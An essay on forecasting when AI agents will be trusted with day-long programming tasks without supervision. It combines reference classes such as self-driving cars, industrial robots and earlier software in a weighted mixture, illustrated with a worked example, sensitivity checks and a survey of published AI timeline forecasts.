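Four groups of earlier technologies and the agents' own record give different dates for trusting agents with long tasks. A forecast based on only one of them depends entirely on that choice. A forecaster can instead combine all five and state how much weight each one gets. This table lists their dates and forecasting records.

| Approach | Convincing demonstration | Paid use without supervision | Wide use | Lag between the first two | Typical forecast error |
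|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 2007 or 2010 | 2020 | Not yet in the United States | 10–13 years, or 8 from the rise of deep learning | Company forecasts about three years too early or worse |
| Industrial robots | 1961 | 1961, for short repeated jobs | By 1999 in Japan's car industry, about 2021 across South Korean manufacturing | None for short jobs, over 30 years for factories without workers | Forecasts for 1990 were 1.4 to 4.1 times too high |
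| Earlier software | Compilers 1953, trading 1987, airliner landing 1965 | 1957, 1987, never | 1958, by 2010, never | 0–4 years, or more than 61 | Slight for office scripts, large for airliners with one pilot at the controls |
| General-purpose technologies (electricity) | 1879 | About 1881 | About 1903 in factories | About 2 years | Few scored forecasts; Krugman underrated the internet |
| Agents' own record | 2024 | No clear case for day-long tasks | Not yet | 4–8 years, by extrapolation | Recent forecasts of time horizons up to about half too low |

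The next table rates how closely each approach resembles an agent that writes software. Such an agent costs little to copy, and tests can check much of its work. Most of its errors are reversible, and it needs little new equipment and few permits.

| Approach | Cost of copying | Ability to check | Reversibility | Physical capital | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Partly alike | Unlike | Unlike | Unlike | Unlike |
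| Industrial robots | Unlike | Alike | Partly alike | Unlike | Alike |
| Earlier software | Alike | Alike | Partly alike | Alike | Partly alike |
| General-purpose technologies | Unlike | Partly alike | Partly alike | Unlike | Alike |
| Agents' own record | Alike | Partly alike | Alike | Alike | Alike |

These ratings are rough judgements and would change for another job. An agent that sends payments is much less like a compiler, because its mistakes are harder to undo.

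### The method

1. Fix the target precisely enough that two people who disagree today would later agree on whether it had happened.
2. Turn each class into a probability distribution over lags. Call it F_i(t), the chance that the event happens within *t* years if agents follow class *i*.
3. Give each class a weight w_i according to how closely it resembles agents, so that the weights add up to 1.
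4. Mix the distributions: P(T ≤ t) = Σ w_i × F_i(t), where *T* is the time until the event.
5. Multiply each weight by the probability that its class gave to what happened in 2025 and 2026, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

Forecasters often skip the first step of defining what they are predicting. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, complains that the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its latest predictions with "AGI 2027" and no definition. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Benaich is stricter than most forecasters in other respects. He grades the report's predictions every year, and of last year's ten, he graded two right, five partly right and three wrong.

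Vague targets also make old forecasts hard to use. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) marks the prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as missed. Many programmers were giving agents work by then, so whether it missed depends on what "join the workforce" means.

### A worked forecast for programming

Suppose we are forecasting the date by which paying customers have given agents 10,000 programming jobs that would each take a skilled person at least eight hours, and have fully reviewed at most a tenth of the results. We count time from the Devin demonstration in March 2024.

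Lags can't be negative and sometimes run very long, so a lognormal distribution is a convenient choice. It needs two numbers, a median lag *m* and a spread *s*:

F(t) = Φ(ln(t/m) ÷ ln *s*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. About two-thirds of the probability lies between *m* ÷ *s* and *m* × *s*. Every number in the next table is illustrative, including the weights.

| Approach | Median lag | Reason for the median | Spread | Chance by early December 2026 | Chance by end of 2030 | Starting weight | Updated weight |
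|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' own record | 6 years | Middle of the range from 2028 to 2031 | 1.5 | 2.5% | 62.1% | 40% | 44% |
| Earlier software | 4 years | Compilers | 3 | 36.0% | 68.5% | 20% | 14% |
| Self-driving cars | 10 years | Between 8 and 13 years | 2 | 3.0% | 28.9% | 20% | 22% |
| General-purpose technologies | 7 years | Between electricity's first customers (2 years) and wide factory use (24) | 3 | 19.3% | 49.0% | 10% | 9% |
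| Industrial robots | 30 years | GM's failed attempt at a factory without workers | 2 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 10% | 11% |

The starting weights follow the likeness table except that self-driving cars get twice the weight of robots. If "alike" scores two points and "partly alike" scores one, robots get five points and cars get one. But the table's five features leave out the best reason for comparing agents with self-driving cars, which is that both rely on learned behaviour in settings nobody can fully describe in advance. Using the points alone would move the median only slightly, from late 2031 to early 2032.

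For the end of 2030, the starting weights give

0.4 × 0.621 + 0.2 × 0.685 + 0.2 × 0.289 + 0.1 × 0.490 + 0.1 × 0.016 ≈ 0.494.

Part of that probability, 0.107, belongs to dates that have already passed. Assume that the event hasn't happened yet, although the published usage data can't rule it out. The corrected figure is

(0.494 − 0.107) ÷ (1 − 0.107) ≈ 43%.

The same correction updates the weights. The earlier-software class implied a 36% chance that customers would already trust agents with such work, and so a 64% chance that they would not, which is what happened. Its weight falls from 20% to 14%. The other weights hardly change, because the other classes mostly implied little chance of such trust this soon.

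| By the end of | Chance that the event has happened |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 21% |
| 2030 | 43% |
| 2032 | 59% |
| 2035 | 71% |
| 2040 | 81% |
| 2050 | 90% |

The median of the combined forecast is late 2031, and the middle 80% of the distribution runs from early 2028 to about 2051. The long tail comes mostly from the robot and car reference classes.

More surprising evidence would change the weights much more. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions, gave a 2.3% chance to the result that AI systems reached in July 2025, and experts gave 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Based on this question alone, someone who had trusted both groups equally should then have favoured the experts by nearly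 four to one (8.6 ÷ 2.3). This ratio measures only the groups' relative accuracy, and both thought the result unlikely.

Giving the agents' own record more weight because it predicted the rise in time horizons so well would bias the comparison against the other classes, since the history of robots provides no probability for a METR score. The worked example already favors the agents' record slightly, because the median of six years draws on data from as late as November 2026. A stricter test would use only the distribution that someone could have written down at the end of 2024.

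### Removing one class at a time

| Class removed | Median | Chance by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Late 2031 | 43% |
| Agents' own record | Early 2035 | 29% |
| Earlier software | Late 2031 | 42% |
| Self-driving cars | Early 2031 | 48% |
| General-purpose technologies | Late 2031 | 44% |
| Industrial robots | Early 2031 | 49% |

Removing the agents' record delays the median by more than three years, while removing any other class moves it by less than one year. Giving all five classes equal weight produces a median of late 2033. So a forecaster with limited time should examine the assumptions behind the extrapolation, especially whether success on real work is growing as fast as success on tests, rather than debate whether the robot class should get a weight of 5% or 10%.

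This kind of check also answers a common complaint that forecasting from reference classes turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, replies that even then one can see which classes a person has to rely on to reach a very high or very low number. In the example, getting a median before 2030 requires relying heavily on earlier software or on an optimistic reading of the agents' record.

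### Why the averaging rule matters

The mixture formula takes an arithmetic mean of the probabilities. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. They convert each probability *p* to odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), raise each to the power of its weight, multiply the results together, and convert the product back to a probability. In the worked example, this lowers the forecast for the end of 2030 from 43% to 37%, and for the end of 2028 from 21% to 15%. Without the robots, the two methods' 2030 forecasts agree to within a percentage point.

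The gap between the arithmetic and geometric means can be far larger. Freitas-Groff used reference classes to estimate the risks from AI more capable than people, which is a different subject from deployment. For one class, the emergence of a species much more intelligent than those before it, one quantity estimated was the share of other species' resources that the new species would take in 50 years. The estimates ranged from less than one in ten billion to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean was 5.99%, and their weighted geometric mean was 0.0141%, more than 400 times smaller.

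Two invented estimates show why. The arithmetic mean of 50% and one in a billion is about 25%, because the tiny estimate can at most halve the large one. The geometric mean of their odds gives about 0.003%, because moving from one in a million to one in a billion counts as much as any other thousandfold change. A single extreme estimate can therefore dominate the result. (Freitas-Groff calls the work rough, and rightly: the arithmetic mean listed for AI's future share of the economy is below the smallest estimate listed for it, which a weighted average can't be.)

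The arithmetic mean is usually the better rule for combining reference classes. If a 10% weight means a one-in-ten chance that agents will follow the history of robots, the laws of probability require the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean makes more sense for pooling forecasts from people who have studied the same question, since someone who gives a near-zero probability may know something the others don't. The 1.6% for robots isn't based on such knowledge. It follows from the invented spread, and doubling that spread would make it several times larger.

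### Semi-informative priors

Reference classes can also set the chance of success per year. Tom Davidson used them this way in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He considered when someone should expect AGI if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that nobody had yet built AGI. The report defines AGI as programs that perform virtually any mental task as well as any person and at no greater cost.

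The simplest version treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. If the chance in the first year was 1/*X*, then after *n* years without success the chance in the next year is 1/(*X* + *n*), and the chance of success within *m* years is

*m* ÷ (*X* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Laplace's rule of succession sets *X* at 2. After 64 failures, it gives a probability of 16/81, or about 20%, for AGI by 2036. But it also implies, absurdly, that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year.

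Davidson instead chose *X* from reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and technologies that transformed work and society. These suggested a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives 16 ÷ 379, or about 4%.

Davidson also counted trials by growth in researchers' labour and in computing power, which raised the central estimate to 8% and 15% respectively. For the final forecast, Davidson put 30% of the initial weight on each of the three ways of counting and 10% on AGI being impossible, then adjusted the weights for the failures so far. This gave a probability of about 8% for AGI by 2036, and plausible inputs gave results from 1% to 18%. Davidson describes the choice of classes as highly subjective and the weights as intuitive.

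The same formula can be applied to the programming target. If the classes suggest a first-year chance of one in ten, then after three years without success the chance by the end of 2030 is 4 ÷ 16 = 25%. A first-year chance of one in six gives 4 ÷ 12 ≈ 33%. Both figures are lower than the mixture's 43% because the formula lowers the chance after every year without success and ignores the measured improvement in agents. Ignoring progress made sense for AGI in 2021, when nobody agreed on how to measure the remaining distance, but for agents it discards useful evidence.

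A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's method, called the method useless, arguing that building AGI has no clear first trial and that we can't infer the chance of success in later trials from the chance in one. Davidson's report had anticipated part of this objection. It argues that the trials needn't be literally true because they are only a device for producing a reasonable spread of probability over the total effort required. That defence justifies the arithmetic, but the forecast still depends mostly on the chance of success in the first year, which nobody can observe.

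### Offshoring, a class forecasters usually leave out

A firm that moves office work abroad hands it to people it can't watch, who cost less and return the results electronically. This resembles delegating to an AI agent in ways that installing a robot arm doesn't. The workers could also do the job from the start, so the history of offshoring shows how long firms take to use an ability that already exists.

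The economist Alan Blinder made the best-known forecast of offshoring. In *Fear of Offshoring* (2005), he argued that cheap communication was starting a "Third Industrial Revolution", though the United States had so far lost fewer than a million service jobs to offshoring. In a shorter version, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006, he guessed that 42 to 56 million American jobs were potentially offshorable. In 2007 he ranked more than 800 occupations by how easily firms could move them abroad. Programmers and data entry clerks got the maximum score of 100. In the journal version, *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?* (2009), he estimated that 22 to 29% of American jobs, or 29 to 38 million, could be offshored within a decade or two.

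Blinder repeatedly said that only a fraction of these jobs would move, but critics still read his estimate as a forecast of losses. ITIF's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2006) summarised it as one in three American jobs "being shipped overseas". The research firm Forrester had forecast that 3.4 million service jobs would actually move by 2015, about a tenth of Blinder's figure.

A decade later, Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched Blinder's scores to employment data for 414 occupations and found no relationship between offshorability and job growth. People in the high-scoring occupations had become more likely to work from home, but inside the United States. Ozimek wrote for Upwork, a remote freelancing marketplace that had an interest in this conclusion, although the main data came from the Census Bureau. Some offshoring could still have happened if demand for programmers grew fast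 enough to hide it. Blinder conceded in a 2019 remark to the New York Times, reprinted in Governing (2019), that he had "missed the boat" in expecting the wage gap to send work to India rather than South Dakota, and that he had given little thought to the other costs of moving it.

Some of the shift came late. Revelio Labs' *American Companies Are Offshoring High-Paying, Remote-Friendly Jobs* (2025) used online career profiles to track American multinationals from 2019 to 2024. Jobs suited to remote work grew by 49% abroad and 34% at home, while other jobs grew by about 29% in both places. The pandemic had forced firms to learn to manage people remotely. Part of the growth abroad probably served foreign customers, so not all of it was work that left the United States.

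Offshoring is of little use for forecasting the worked target, because firms were already paying for remote work with little supervision when Blinder wrote. It is more relevant to wide use. The visible shift in employment came at least 12 years after Blinder judged that a quarter of jobs could move offshore. If agents become able to do most office work on their own between 2028 and 2031, a 12-year delay would put a visible shift between 2040 and 2043. Agents could spread faster, since a firm can start a thousand copies in an afternoon and they work the same hours as its staff. But a manager who can't specify work clearly enough for an offshore contractor will have the same trouble with an agent.

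### Forecasts on record

Most published forecasts ask what AI will be able to do, so none of them directly tests the worked example.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). These dates assume that it happens before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. Including the other 20% would move the experts' median to roughly the late 2050s. The 2050 median is consistent with a median of 2031 for an agent doing a day's programming unsupervised, because an agent could do that decades before it beat the best lawyers, accountants and architects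 at nearly everything.

The panel also forecast when a model would succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks on METR's benchmark. Experts said 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. Reaching that level is one requirement for the worked target, though the benchmark's conditions are easier than those of real work. The panel seems to have expected slow progress. Its experts thought the 80% horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. The best agents have probably passed eight hours since then. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, warned that a median leaves out much of the variation in forecasts. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

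Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is far more optimistic. On 25 November 2026, he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, Digg reported that month. Legg has used the term to mean an agent that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. That is a much lower bar than beating top professionals everywhere, but it still concerns ability rather than deployment. A firm might keep checking such an agent's work for years, as it would a typical new employee's in a job where mistakes are expensive.

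Metaculus, a site that pools many people's forecasts, has two similar questions. In July 2026, the median date for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was September 2027. In March, the median for the stricter *When will the first general AI system be devised* was September 2032. Both questions cover systems that developers have devised, tested and announced, whether or not anybody relies on them.

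Two forecasts about programming come closer. Kokotajlo and other forecasters at the AI Futures Project predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines this as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Lee reports that Kokotajlo's date was 2028 as of April, and the group's later update gives a slightly earlier one. This target measures how much a company values the AI, so a company could meet it while its remaining staff still reviewed every change.

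Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecasts that by early 2027, AI will succeed more often than not at tasks that would take a research engineer at an AI company a full day with little background on the task. OpenAI's agents still couldn't finish most of its much shorter research tasks in October 2026, so this forecast could easily be wrong. Even if it comes true, customers would have no reason to stop checking the work of an AI that succeeds slightly more than half the time.

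Mantic (2026) has an open question about permission: whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind will confirm by the end of 2027 that an agent started and managed a $10 million training run without human approval. This is a stricter test of trust than the target in the worked example, because nobody can get the money back. But a yes would show only that one expert user had trusted one agent once. To measure how much ordinary customers trust agents with paid work, it would be better to ask what share of day-long jobs they review in full.

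### The case against mixing

The method's main weakness is that forecasters choose the classes after seeing how they turned out. They already know that self-driving cars came late and that FORTRAN spread within a year. A forecaster who expects agents to arrive slowly can add nuclear power and supersonic airliners to the list, while one who expects them soon can add smartphones, and the formula will give a forecast either way. Writing down the classes and weights before looking up the dates would help, but it is too late to do that for these famous cases.

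How a forecaster divides the classes also affects the forecast. With equal weights, earlier software gets one-fifth of the weight. If compilers, office scripts, automated trading and autopilots each count as a separate class, software gets half, even though the evidence hasn't changed. Freitas-Groff reduces the weights of classes that largely repeat one another, which is sensible but requires another judgement.

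The histories also overlap. Robotaxis and agents both depend on deep learning, and computers belong to the general-purpose technology class but also ran all the earlier software. Agreement between two such classes is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones. Five classes, one of them with a single history, are also too few to establish how often surprises occur. Agents may follow none of these paths. A serious accident could lead governments to ban unsupervised use, or self-improving agents could make every earlier lag irrelevant. Davidson reserved 10% for AGI being impossible, and a cautious forecaster could likewise reserve a tenth of the weight for "none of the above" and spread it over a very wide range of dates.

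The weights in the mixture are guesses, so the 43% figure is no more reliable than they are. But a forecaster who uses only self-driving cars has also assigned weights, 100% to that class and zero to the other four, and very few people would defend those weights if they had to write them down.
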